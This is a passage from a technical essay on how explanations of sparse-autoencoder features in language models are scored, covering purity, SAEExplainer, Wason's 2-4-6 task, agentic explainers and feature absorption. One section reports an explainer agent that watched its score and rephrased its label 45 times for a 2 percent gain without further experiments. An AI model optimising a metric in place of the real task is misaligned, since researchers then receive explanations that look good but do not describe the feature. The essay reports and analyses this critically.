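which is 0 if the activations do not separate the two sets and 1 if they separate them perfectly. (Ties should count half. The printed formula gives them nothing, so a feature that was inactive on every text would score 1.)

**Responsiveness** uses only natural text. Puri and colleagues take the 50 sentences with the strongest activations and 450 with weaker ones. The evaluating model rates each sentence 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the description. They discard the sentences rated 1 and apply the same formula to the activations of those rated 2 and those rated 0.

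**Purity** uses the same ratings but asks whether the strongest activations fall on text that fits the description. It is the average precision,

purity = Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) × p_j,

where the sum runs over every possible activation cutoff j, from the highest down. Here r_j is the share of fitting sentences that lie above the cutoff, and p_j is the share of sentences above the cutoff that fit. Puri and colleagues treat the feature as a detector, so their p_j is what the earlier sections call recall, measured on the text above that cutoff.

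**Faithfulness** measures the feature's effect on what the model writes. The researchers multiply the feature's activation by factors from −50 to 50, let the model continue 50 natural texts, and have the evaluating model judge how many continuations express the description. If R_max is the highest share at any setting and R₀ is the share with the feature switched off, then

faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀).

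The scores respond differently to a description that is too narrow.

| Score | Would a narrow description lower it? |
|---|---|
| Clarity | No, because all the generated text fits the description |
| Responsiveness | Only if the text it misses activates the feature about as strongly as the text it covers, or more |
| Purity | Under the same condition, but the drop is much larger |
| Faithfulness | Yes, if strengthening the feature also produces the kinds of text that the description omits |

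Boggust and colleagues, who used several of these scores, write that overly narrow descriptions score poorly on responsiveness and purity. The legal feature is a counterexample. A FADE sample of 500 passages would contain about 55 contracts, 18 other legal passages and 427 inactive ones. Every contract has a higher activation than every other passage, so the label "contracts" scores 1 on both measures, as does "legal text". Purity doesn't penalize "contracts" for leaving out the rulings and wills, which have lower activations, because r_j stops rising once the cutoff has passed the last contract.

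If court rulings make up half of the weaker legal text, the sample would contain about nine, all ranked below the contracts. The label "court rulings" would then score about 0.76 on responsiveness but only 0.12 on purity. Purity can therefore be used to detect a label that misses the strongest activations, but not one that fits only those, which is the kind an explainer usually produces when shown top-activating examples.

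Generated text can reveal a different kind of error, a description that is too broad. One feature in the study responds to the expression "under one's belt", but its description was "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, presumably because few of the 500 natural sentences mentioned any other kind of belt, but clarity was low because a model that writes about belts mostly writes about clothing.

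These errors seem to be more common with larger SAEs. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia's descriptions had an average clarity of 0.43 with an SAE of about 16,000 features and 0.29 with one of about 65,000. Responsiveness fell only from 0.67 to 0.64, and purity from 0.60 to 0.56. Puri and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE divides concepts more finely, which makes the exact one harder for explainers to name. This fits Gao and colleagues' expectation that overly broad explanations would become more common as SAEs grow.

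### High simulation scores with low purity

Puri and colleagues also examined descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B neurons from an explainer trained to do well on the simulation test. Many had high simulation scores but low purity. The top tenth by simulation score had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the rest, and lower purity, so choosing labels by simulation score would have made the purity problem worse.

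Low purity can result from the neuron itself, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things will have low purity under any description that names just one of them. But when Puri and colleagues wrote new descriptions of the same neurons, responsiveness and purity rose significantly while clarity fell slightly, so the original descriptions were at least partly responsible. Puri and colleagues think this happened because the training favoured something close to clarity and left out the other scores.

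These results depend on the evaluating model's ratings. GPT-4o mini, which did most of the rating, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 79 percent of the sentences that GPT-4o rated as clear examples.

### Training an explainer on generated text

He and colleagues used activations on generated text as a training signal for SAEExplainer. Unlike most explainers, SAEExplainer doesn't read example passages. The researchers add the feature's direction to the explainer's own internal state, and the explainer puts it into words. Training has three stages:

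1. The explainer learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels.
2. For each of several thousand new features, it writes six candidate explanations. Another model writes four short texts for each candidate, and the researchers measure the feature's activation on them.
3. The researchers pair the candidate with the highest score with a lower-scoring one, and train the explainer to prefer the first. They then repeat the second and third stages with the improved explainer.

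The score of a candidate e is the highest activation among its four texts,

s(e) = max(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄).

An explanation gets full marks if at least one of four generated texts activates the feature. One that holds for only one subtype therefore gets full marks if that subtype activates the feature strongly, and a gerrymandered list with only one correct item can too. A broad explanation with a precision of 0.25 would get full marks 68 percent of the time (1 − 0.75⁴).

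He and colleagues graded the finished explainer with two other scores based on generated text. *SAGE* (2025) defines the first, generative accuracy, as the share of generated texts whose activation exceeds half of a recorded maximum. The second, the input score, comes from *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). A model writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the explanation passes if the first five have the higher average activation. The prompt includes the line "you don't have to include all groups", so when an explanation is a list, the model can skip the doubtful parts.

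The table shows these measures for the legal feature, assuming that its weaker activations are meaningful and that the texts for "legal text" match the natural proportions.

| Measure | "Contracts" | "Legal text" |
|---|---|---|
| Training score, on average | 8 | 5.5 |
| Generative accuracy | 100% | 20% |
| Input score | pass | pass |
| Recall | 0.2 | 1 |

Four texts about the law would include at least one contract 59 percent of the time, and the two labels would then tie. "Contracts" would win the other 41 percent of the time. Because "legal text" could never win, training would push the explainer towards "contracts", which misses four-fifths of the activating text.

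He and colleagues found signs of this pressure in their own results. As they increased the number of candidates per feature from two to six to ten, generative accuracy kept rising, but the output score, which measures how well an explanation matches the feature's effect on the model's writing, kept falling. They suggest that choosing explanations by activation "inherently narrows the semantic scope", and describe a tradeoff between maximizing activation and preserving broad meaning. They ran this test on one layer of one model.

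### The Dart feature

Neuronpedia's label for the Dart feature in Gemma 2 9B is about web development and programming instructions. It is probably too broad, since the sentence written from it produced zero activation. SAEExplainer's full label mentions Dart and its "dart:core" library, particularly in relation to a file from the Flutter toolkit and the "Zone" class, as well as "async" and "Future". A sentence written from this label reached an activation of 135.54, higher than Neuronpedia's recorded maximum of 80.589 for the feature. The new label therefore gives a reader a much better idea of how to activate the feature.

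But the more specific label may be too narrow. The sentence that reached 135.54 contains all five of the label's specific items in 19 words, which shows that together they are enough to activate the feature strongly, but not that any one of them is necessary. The sentence would have scored just as high if the feature responded to all Dart code, or to similar code in other languages. Beating the recorded maximum does not help settle this, because natural text rarely has so many likely triggers in one sentence. So one label could be too broad and the other too narrow.

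To check whether the new label is too narrow, a researcher could draw 50 random passages from the natural text that activates the feature and count how many the label covers. The label is nearly right if 45 are about Dart, but too narrow if only ten are and the rest are code in other languages. The word "particularly" makes the count harder because it leaves unclear whether Dart code without the Flutter file or the "Zone" class fits the label. The researcher could also test sentences about Rust, another language with "async" functions and a "Future" type, to see whether Dart itself matters.

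For a ship feature in Llama 3.1 8B, the explainer's label after learning to imitate Neuronpedia was "references to naval ships and their specifications". None of the texts generated from that label activated the feature enough to count. After one round of training, the label described shipbuilding and naval history, especially ship classes and their fates, and generative accuracy was 0.8. The final label added the Royal Navy and scored 1.0. Each test used ten texts, so the last step added only two successes, which don't show whether the feature also responds to American or Japanese ships.

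### SAEExplainer's other results

SAEExplainer did well on most of the study's other measures. He and colleagues compared it with labels from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Neuronpedia's default explainer, and with an earlier method, Activation Oracles. They used 300 new features from each of six layers, two in each of three models. SAEExplainer had the highest generative accuracy in all six layers, and the highest input and output scores in five of them. The table gives the percentages for one layer of Gemma 2 9B.

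| Source of labels | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default | 21.0 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 71.3 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9 | 77.0 | 63.3 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

The researchers used different prompts for training and evaluation, which guards against an explainer that has only adapted to one prompt. But generative accuracy and the input score, like the training score, don't detect when an explanation leaves out text that activates the feature. The output score is better evidence because it does not use text written from the explanation. Researchers amplify the target feature and two random features separately, and a judge picks which of the three resulting sets of model output best matches the explanation. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. An explanation that is too narrow can still pass, because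 it only has to match the target feature's output better than it matches the other two sets.

He and colleagues also checked how often features with very different directions received very similar labels. The rate was 3.7 percent for SAEExplainer and 15.9 percent for Neuronpedia. More specific labels are easier to tell apart even when they are too narrow, so the lower rate does not show whether the Dart label is accurate.

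In the human test, three people each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read an explanation and chose between a text that strongly activated the feature and a similar text that did not. They averaged 43.7 correct answers with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's. This is the study's best evidence that the labels help people, because the activating texts were not written to fit the labels. However, the activating texts came from the top of the activation range, and an inexact label can be enough to choose correctly between two texts. For example, someone who knew only the label "contracts" would probably choose correctly between a court ruling that activated the feature and a political speech that did not.

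SAEExplainer's labels are therefore clearly better than Neuronpedia's default labels at describing text that activates a feature strongly. None of these measures shows what share of all activating text the labels cover.

### Adding natural text that activates the feature

The simplest remedy is to use generated text to measure precision and natural activating text to measure recall. The natural text has to come from the whole activation range. *SAGE* comes close, because it reports generative accuracy alongside a simulation score on new passages with high, medium and low activations. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) scores explanations on both generated and natural images, but its natural images are the ones that activate the feature most. An explanation that fits only the strongest activations can therefore pass both tests.

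To test a single explanation, a researcher could have a model write 50 texts that fit it and count how many activate the feature, then draw 50 natural activating passages at random and count how many the explanation covers. "Contracts" would score 100 percent on the first count and about 20 percent on the second. Both counts should use a low cutoff for activation. With a cutoff of half the maximum, the correct label "legal text" would score 20 percent on generated text, as it did on generative accuracy, and would look worse than "contracts."

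It is best to report the two numbers separately, because generated texts are not a random sample of what the explanation covers in a corpus. Training needs a single score, though, and the harmonic mean of the two would be a reasonable choice. It would be 0.33 for "contracts" and 1 for "legal text", the reverse of how SAEExplainer's training score would rank them. This would take more computation. With six candidates per feature, a scorer would have to make 300 judgments about natural passages, whereas He and colleagues needed only 24 generated texts. Using ten natural passages per candidate would reduce that to 60 judgments, which would still usually be enough to tell a recall of 0.2 from 1.

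## Revising an explanation by trying to break it

The explanation "contract clauses" is too narrow for the legal feature, but testing it only on contract clauses cannot show this, because they all activate the feature. People faced the same problem in a 1960 psychology experiment, and the solution leads to a procedure for repairing narrow explanations.

### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students proposed other sets of three numbers and learned whether each one fitted. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude", but most students thought of a narrower one, such as "numbers that go up by two". They tested it with sets like 8-10-12, which always fitted the real rule because numbers that go up by two are also in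 increasing order.

Only six students got the rule right on their first announcement. They had tried an average of eight sets each, with 1.79 that didn't fit their current idea for every one that did. The 22 students whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four sets each, and their ratio was 0.24.

A no doesn't necessarily help. Someone who believes in "up by two" and tries 6-4-2 gets a no, as expected. Only a yes for a set outside the rule can show that the rule is too narrow. One student announced several rules about equal gaps, then tried 1-4-9, which increases but has unequal gaps. The yes led straight to the right answer. Wason recommends testing a rule this way, with a case that resembles earlier successes but breaks the rule.

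Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call testing cases that fit one's hypothesis a positive test strategy. They show that it can be useful, depending on how the hypothesis is wrong. The table applies their analysis to feature explanations.

| The explanation is | Text that fits it refutes it | Text that doesn't fit it refutes it |
|---|---|---|
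| too narrow | never | if the text activates the feature |
| too broad | if the text leaves the feature inactive | never |
| both | if the text leaves the feature inactive | if the text activates the feature |
| entirely wrong | always | if the text activates the feature |
| exactly right | never | never |

A researcher doesn't know in advance which row applies, so a thorough test needs text of both kinds.

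Klayman and Ha add that when a property is rare, random cases that a hypothesis doesn't cover seldom refute it. In the invented corpus from earlier sections, the narrow explanation leaves 99,750 snippets uncovered, including 750 of the 1,000 that activate the feature. A random uncovered snippet therefore has only a 0.75 percent chance of activating the feature, and it would take about 400 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding one that does. Starting from snippets known to activate the feature is far quicker, because three random ones have a 98 percent chance of including one that the explanation misses.

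Sampling natural text that activates the feature is the best way to find out whether an explanation is too narrow. It is less useful for working out which words of the explanation to change, and it can't help when the collection lacks the relevant text. Inputs written to test the explanation can help with both problems, provided they stay close to the explanation.

### Language models on the same task

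Language models can also favour tests that fit their current hypothesis. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) replaced the numbers with words. A game might begin with three vertebrates when the rule is "animals", so a player's first hypothesis is usually too narrow. Twelve models played 100 games each. The best, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75 percent of games, and only 27 percent of its tests fitted its current hypothesis. For models not trained to reason at length, 66 to 82 percent of tests fitted the hypothesis, and none of these models won more than 41 percent of games. The link between success and a lower share of fitting tests also held across individual games after the researchers allowed for differences between models, which suggests that it doesn't simply reflect stronger models being better at everything.

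Changing the instructions gives more direct evidence. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to discover number rules like Wason's. One prompt told the model to pick a property of its last three numbers and propose a set that was opposite in that respect. This raised the average success rate from 42 to 55 percent for the six models that reasoned before answering, and from 19 to 25 percent for the five that didn't. Another prompt, which asked for one rule for the sets that fit and another for those that don't, raised the first group's average to 57 percent but lowered the second group's to 13 percent.

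Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, gained only five points from either prompt, so current models may need less prompting of this kind. The hidden rules in both studies also tended to be broader than the obvious guess, which makes it unusually valuable to test cases that the hypothesis excludes.

### Dropping one restriction at a time

Changing one property at a time works for explanations as well. A restriction is any part of an explanation that rules text out. "Contract clauses about late payment" has three: the text comes from a contract, it concerns a payment, and the payment is late. To find out which restrictions belong in the explanation:

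1. List the restrictions.
2. Write at least five texts that meet all of them, and record the feature's activations as a baseline. Editing natural passages that activate the feature is safer than inventing short sentences, which may lack context that the feature needs.
3. Choose one restriction. Write texts that meet all the others but not that one, and change as little else as possible.
4. Measure the feature. If it activates on all these texts, remove the restriction. If it activates on some, work out what they have in common and loosen the restriction to include them. If it activates on none, keep the restriction.
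5. When every restriction has had its turn, start again with the wider explanation. Stop when nothing more can go.
6. Test the outer limit with hard negatives. Also test unfamiliar examples of whatever the wider explanation now includes.
7. Compare the old and new explanations on fresh natural passages, because the revision has been fitted to the test texts.

Five texts per restriction is a minimum. If a feature activates on 30 percent of the texts that lack a restriction, there is a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵) that it will activate on none of five such texts, and a 3 percent chance that it will activate on none of ten.

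### A feature in two rounds

Suppose an explainer describes a feature as "doctors' warnings about the side effects of antibiotics". The activations in this example are invented, and each figure in the first table is an average over five texts.

| Restriction dropped | Example | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| none | The doctor warned her that the antibiotic could cause a rash. | 7.0 |
| doctors | The leaflet warns that this antibiotic can cause a rash. | 6.8 |
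| antibiotics | The doctor warned her that the painkiller could upset her stomach. | 7.2 |
| doctors and antibiotics | The leaflet warns that this painkiller can upset the stomach. | 6.9 |
| warnings | The doctor noted that the antibiotic had given her a rash. | 0.3 |
| side effects | The doctor warned her that the antibiotic was out of stock. | 0.1 |

The feature doesn't need a doctor or an antibiotic, but it does need a warning and a side effect. The row that drops both the doctor and the antibiotic is necessary because a feature that required at least one of them would still activate when either was dropped alone. Removing both restrictions from the explanation would then make it too broad. Here the feature still activates with both dropped, so the explanation becomes "warnings about the side effects of medicines".

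In the second round, the researcher drops "medicines" and writes five warnings about other kinds of harm.

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| The label warns that the bleach can burn your skin. | 6.1 |
| The label warns that the glue can make you dizzy. | 5.9 |
| The label warns that the pesticide can make you sick. | 5.8 |
| The sign warns that you can slip on the icy path. | 0 |
| The sign warns that the dog can bite. | 0 |

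The feature activates on warnings about products but not on the other two, a pattern that the average, 3.6, would hide. The researcher therefore widens the explanation to "warnings that a product can harm the person using it".

That wording goes beyond the evidence, because all three products are chemicals. The researcher therefore tests the outer limit.

| Text | Fits the new explanation? | Activation |
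|---|---|---|
| The manual warns that the saw can cut your hand. | yes | 0.2 |
| The label warns that the bleach can fade dark clothes. | no | 0.1 |
| The label says that the bleach will not burn your skin. | no | 0.4 |

The saw example shows that "product" is too broad. The feature stays inactive on the two sentences about bleach, as the explanation predicts, so it seems to require both harm to a person and an actual warning. If more tools give the same result as the saw, the final explanation is "warnings that a substance can harm the person using it", which is as short as the original and covers far more cases.

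The procedure can't find a second, unrelated concept. For a feature that responds to both baking and tax law, dropping restrictions from "baking" might lead to cooking or food, but never to tax law. Huang and colleagues often found such unrelated concepts, so a random sample of activating text is still necessary. The procedure is deduced from the logic of the 2-4-6 task, and none of the studies described here measured how well all its steps work together on features.

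### Agents that test their own explanations

Several research groups have automated parts of this process with agents, which are language models that run experiments over many steps. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* starts from the idea that some features may seem uninterpretable only because explainers get one attempt.

In *SAGE*, GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes several explanations. For each one, it writes a test text, measures the feature's activation and chooses between four responses:

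- accept the explanation, if the activation is strong;
- reject it, if repeated tests fail;
- refine it, if the result is a partial match;
- write a different test, if the result contradicts the prediction.

At the end, it combines the accepted explanations into one description.

Most of these tests use text that should activate the feature, so they work best on explanations that are too broad. One label described a feature as detecting negative contractions ending in "n't". When "won't" and "don't" produced no activation, the agent narrowed the label to "can't". If the original label had been "can't" and the feature had responded to every contraction, each test of "can't" would have succeeded, and the agent would have accepted the overly narrow label.

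*SAGE* does test some text outside the explanation. Its prompts call for at least one hypothesis about text that should not activate the feature, and the final review can lead to more such tests. For a feature that responds to "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", the final label excludes near misses such as "Amsterdam" and "hamster". But the prompts also encourage specific hypotheses, and no step requires the agent to drop a restriction.

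*SAGE* compares its method with Neuronpedia's on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. Averaged over the twelve layers, generative accuracy was 0.59 for *SAGE*'s explanations and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's, though a narrow explanation can score well on this measure. The simulation scores on natural passages were closer, at 0.71 and 0.64. *SAGE*'s explanations are therefore much better for producing text that activates a feature, but only slightly better for predicting its activations in general.

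### FeatureExplainer's matched controls

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) relies more on tests outside the explanation. For each explanation, its FeatureExplainer agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. The agent ranks the competing explanations on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing scores, the difference in activation between the two groups of texts, and a language model's rating. It then revises the weakest points, for up to four rounds in the main experiment.

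A control that activates the feature can show that an explanation is too narrow. However, the agent decides when to stop by checking whether new controls reveal more false positives (inactive text that seems to fit the explanation), not whether they reveal activating text that the explanation misses. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando think the loop mainly adds missing conditions and corrects labels that are too broad.

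One feature's original label was about knowledge and understanding in discussions of technology. The agent improved the label by discovering that the text also had to be in informal French, but all four revised labels kept the restriction to technology or troubleshooting. An informal French sentence about cooking would test whether the topic matters or was just common in the examples.

The headline result is how often a revised label outranked the original.

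| Model running the agent | Features | Original ranked first | A revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

These win rates don't show that revision improves a typical label, because each original was compared with four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80 percent of the time. Gemini and Claude had win rates of about 80 percent, and GPT-4o mini's was lower. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final label, on new test texts.

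Cost is not much of an obstacle. With GPT-4o mini, the agent made 13 calls per feature instead of one, and the cost per feature rose from $0.0002 to $0.006. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that a much more expensive model would still cost less than $0.13 per feature.

### When careful explanations score worse

An agent can run good experiments and still write a bad explanation if it is trying to please a flawed score. Parkhamchuk and Payne encountered this problem in a project for the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for alignment research. They began with Delphi, EleutherAI's standard labelling software, and checked its explanations of the first 50 features in one layer of a Gemma 2 2B SAE. A good explanation had to:

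- account for most of the feature's activations;
- take up no more than two short sentences;
- allow for edge cases and weaker activations;
- have clear boundaries;
- mention any clear effect on the model's output.

By these standards, 19 of the 50 explanations failed. Seven were too narrow or too broad. Another seven described the input when the feature seemed to be about predicting the next word. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One of the long ones used 89 words to list weekday markers and parts of time ranges, when 14 words about times in formal event announcements were enough. With only 50 features, the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 25 and 52 percent.

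Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these faults. Its most useful tool ran four kinds of test: texts that should activate the feature, texts that shouldn't, pairs that differ only in the element under test, and adversarial texts designed to refute the explanation. The pairs come closest to dropping one restriction at a time. For a feature about recorded evidence, sentences about music videos showed that the word "video" wasn't enough to activate it. The agent could also look at weaker activations and amplify the feature to see how it affected the model's writing.

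The comparison covered three sources of explanations on 27 features. Delphi and the agent both used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the human experts used Neuronpedia's tools to test prompts and amplify features. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Source | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features on which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 13 |
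| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 | 1 |

The agent's experiments did not improve the score, but the agent better explained some features that Delphi had got wrong. For example, Delphi had attributed one feature to the word "on", while the agent correctly attributed it to nouns related to television.

The agent's behaviour helps explain the result. It could see its scores as it worked, and its explanations came to resemble Delphi's over successive versions. On one feature, it tested four theories, then rephrased its answer 45 times to try to gain 2 percent, without running another experiment. Three of Wason's students similarly restated the same wrong rule in different words. The agent also rarely amplified features, because what it learned that way didn't improve its scores. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept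 the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent. Training an explainer to maximize activations creates the same kind of pressure to optimize a score.

### Do scorers punish careful qualifications?

Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' explanations were better but scored lower because they mentioned edge cases and weaker activations, and these qualifications made the scorer's predictions less accurate. In their clearest example, Delphi explained a feature as "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5 percent on detection. The expert's explanation, which described activations on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", scored 59 percent.

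In this case, the scorer does seem to be at fault. Suppose that half the test passages activated the feature. Delphi's score then implies that nearly all of the active passages contained "so far", and passages containing "so far" also fit the expert's explanation. A careful reader would accept all of these, and would lose points only if many inactive passages contained "thus far" or "to date". If the scorer correctly rejected every inactive passage, a score of 59 percent means it accepted only about 18 percent of the active ones.

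But the problem may have been the wording rather than the extra content. The scorer may have interpreted "and" as requiring both "so far" and "to date" in a passage, or it may have failed to apply a description of single tokens to whole passages. "The phrases 'so far', 'thus far' or 'to date'" covers the same text and is much easier to apply. Scoring that version would show whether the qualifications or just the awkward wording lowered the score.

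Other examples support the argument less well. An expert wrote that one feature responds to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. This explanation scored 30.5 percent on detection and 26.5 on fuzzing, far below the roughly 50 percent a scorer would get by guessing. It may have fitted the inactive passages better than the active ones, or something may have gone wrong with the test, since the explanation did well when the researchers tried it by hand. For another feature, the expert wrote that it anticipates a next word related to applications. That explanation scored 55 percent, compared with 85.5 for Delphi's description of the input. Detection doesn't measure whether an explanation correctly describes a feature's effect on the next word.

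The overall result also has simpler possible readings. The sample was only 27 features, though a gap of 27 points on detection is too large to dismiss as chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the automatic explanations and scored all the explanations, so it may have favoured its own style. A stronger scorer might also handle qualifications better. Finally, the experts' explanations may have been worse at predicting activations, and an explanation that a capable reader can't apply is partly inadequate. Parkhamchuk and Payne called the experts' explanations better by the same five standards that the experts had written them to meet.

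A direct test would use passages on which the two explanations disagree. For the "so far" feature, a researcher could collect 20 passages that contain "thus far" or "to date" but not "so far". If these passages activate the feature, Delphi's explanation is too narrow despite its score of 97.5 percent. If they don't, the expert added conditions that don't belong in the explanation.

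## Telling a bad explanation from an irregular feature or an unstable score

The explanation "words beginning with S, except 'short'" is close to the truth for one real feature, even though it looks contrived to fit a few examples. A low score may mean that the explanation is wrong, but it may also mean that the feature has no simple description or that different test passages would have produced a higher score.

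A narrow explanation is sometimes correct because the SAE has divided a concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines this as the case where the inputs that activate one broad feature in a small SAE are roughly the union of those that activate several narrower features in a larger SAE, with little overlap among the narrower features' inputs. Chanin and colleagues found two such narrow features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". "Words starting with a lowercase l" is the right explanation of the first, and "words starting with L" would be too broad. An explanation is too narrow only if the feature also activates on text that the explanation leaves out.

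### Features with several meanings

Some features respond to unrelated things, like the earlier one for baking and tax law, and an ordinary test can miss this. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a hypothetical feature that activates only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about one token in 10,000. A test on 1,000 random tokens would have a 90 percent chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no activations, in which case it couldn't reveal either meaning. The study also found that the features that contribute most to an SAE's total activation are less interpretable than the rest, so excluding features that are hard to interpret would remove some of the most important ones.

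One remedy is to group a feature's activating examples before explaining them. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 percent of a feature's activation range, uses a small model to turn each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorts the excerpts into five groups with similar numbers. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each group from its 20 strongest excerpts. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning, this method produced separate descriptions about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

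The method always makes five groups, even when the feature has only one meaning. The researchers therefore measure how similar the five descriptions are to one another and treat a low average as a sign of several meanings. For the legal feature from earlier sections, the five groups might be different kinds of legal document, with a similarity of 0.7 between every pair. For the feature that responds to baking and tax law, three groups might be about baking and two about tax. If the similarity is 0.8 within a topic and 0.2 between topics, the average over the ten pairs is (4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2)/10 = 0.44. Five loosely related descriptions could have the same average, so looking at the individual pairs as well can help.

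A fluent description of a group doesn't prove that the group is real. When the researchers filled the groups with random sentences, Gemini still wrote descriptions. The best of the five descriptions for each group had an average AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.85 for the real groups.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, group descriptions instead of examples:

1. GPT-4o reads text that strongly activates a neuron and writes draft explanations that keep every plausible cue.
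2. It splits the drafts into single conditions, such as "activates when it encounters the symbol '#'".
3. A clustering program groups conditions with similar meanings and keeps the most central one from each group.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each of these for up to five rounds. In each round it writes eight candidates, and the one that best predicts the neuron's activations survives.

They applied this method to 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. It produced on average about five explanations per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting in the last step raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by 0.05 to 0.10.

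The number of explanations is not a reliable count of a neuron's meanings. For one Llama neuron, the drafts yielded 16 conditions and then six final explanations. All six are about programming, and three involve comments or the "#" symbol, so they may describe parts of one broader pattern. One draft had also linked the neuron to words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six mentions them. For another neuron, the three groups were altered spellings of common words, irregular strings of letters, and odd runs of vowels or consonants. A single explanation, "unusual spellings", might cover all three.

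A researcher can check whether a list should become a single broader description by testing something that belongs to the broader category but isn't on the list. For "contracts, court rulings and wills", that could be statutes. If the feature activates on statutes too, "legal text" is probably a better explanation. If it doesn't, the list may be right. Each item also needs its own test, because a combined score can hide a false item. If one of four listed topics is wrong, text written evenly from all four would activate the feature 75 percent of the time, and the explanation would look only slightly imprecise until someone separated the results by topic.

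### General features with gaps

The feature for words beginning with S is an example of absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on a specific case because a more specific feature activates there and also carries the general information.

The penalty that keeps most SAE features inactive can also keep a "starts with S" feature inactive on a word that starts with S. Suppose the model represents the word "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. The SAE could use one feature for each direction, both with an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. It could also use a single feature that points along the sum. The sum has length √2, so that feature needs an activation of about 1.41, and the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct the model's state perfectly, so training favours the one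 with the smaller penalty, which leaves the "starts with S" feature inactive on "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned a separate feature for each. When one concept occurred only alongside another, more general concept, the general concept's feature no longer activated when the specific concept was present.

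They then found the same pattern in a Gemma 2 2B SAE. The "starts with S" feature was inactive on "short", while a feature for that word was active. Its direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the model's representation of "starts with S" as the first feature's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it supplied a similar amount of first-letter information. Switching it off made the model much less likely to name S as the first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the first-letter component from its direction. The model still used the fact that "short" begins with S, but that information was stored in the feature for the word.

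An explainer given only activating words can't discover that "short" is an exception, because that word is never among them. It will write "words beginning with S", which has high recall but imperfect precision. Finding the exceptions requires looking at words that fit the explanation but don't activate the feature, and checking which other features are active on them. If a few words account for most of the failures and each strongly activates a feature of its own, absorption is likely. Whether to add the exceptions to the explanation depends on how much longer they make it.

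Chanin and colleagues used a stricter test. They counted a word as absorbed only if all the main first-letter features were inactive, a simple classifier could still identify the letter from the model's internal state, and one other feature aligned with that letter had a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other. This test misses cases in which several specific features jointly represent the letter or the general feature activates weakly. Even so, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features per token.

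The word "absorption" can also refer to nearly the opposite problem. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study cases in which separate features for apples, bananas and pears give way to one shared fruit feature. Suppose k of these specific concepts are present at once and each active feature costs λ. Separate features cost λk. A shared feature costs λ plus an error of α²k, where α measures how far each fruit departs from the shared direction. The shared feature is cheaper when

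λ > α²k/(k − 1).

The threshold is 2α² when two fruits are present and 1.25α² when five are. Above that threshold, "fruit" is the right explanation of the shared feature and "apples" is too narrow. In Chanin and colleagues' sense, the right explanation might be "fruit except apples".

Some newer SAEs have less absorption. A Matryoshka SAE learns nested sets of features, and even the smallest set must rebuild the model's state on its own during training, which encourages the SAE to keep general concepts intact. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites tests on Gemma 2 2B in which this design substantially reduced absorption, but adds that it doesn't fully solve the problems of SAEs. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for the Gemma 3 models are trained this way.

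### Text written from examples instead of an explanation

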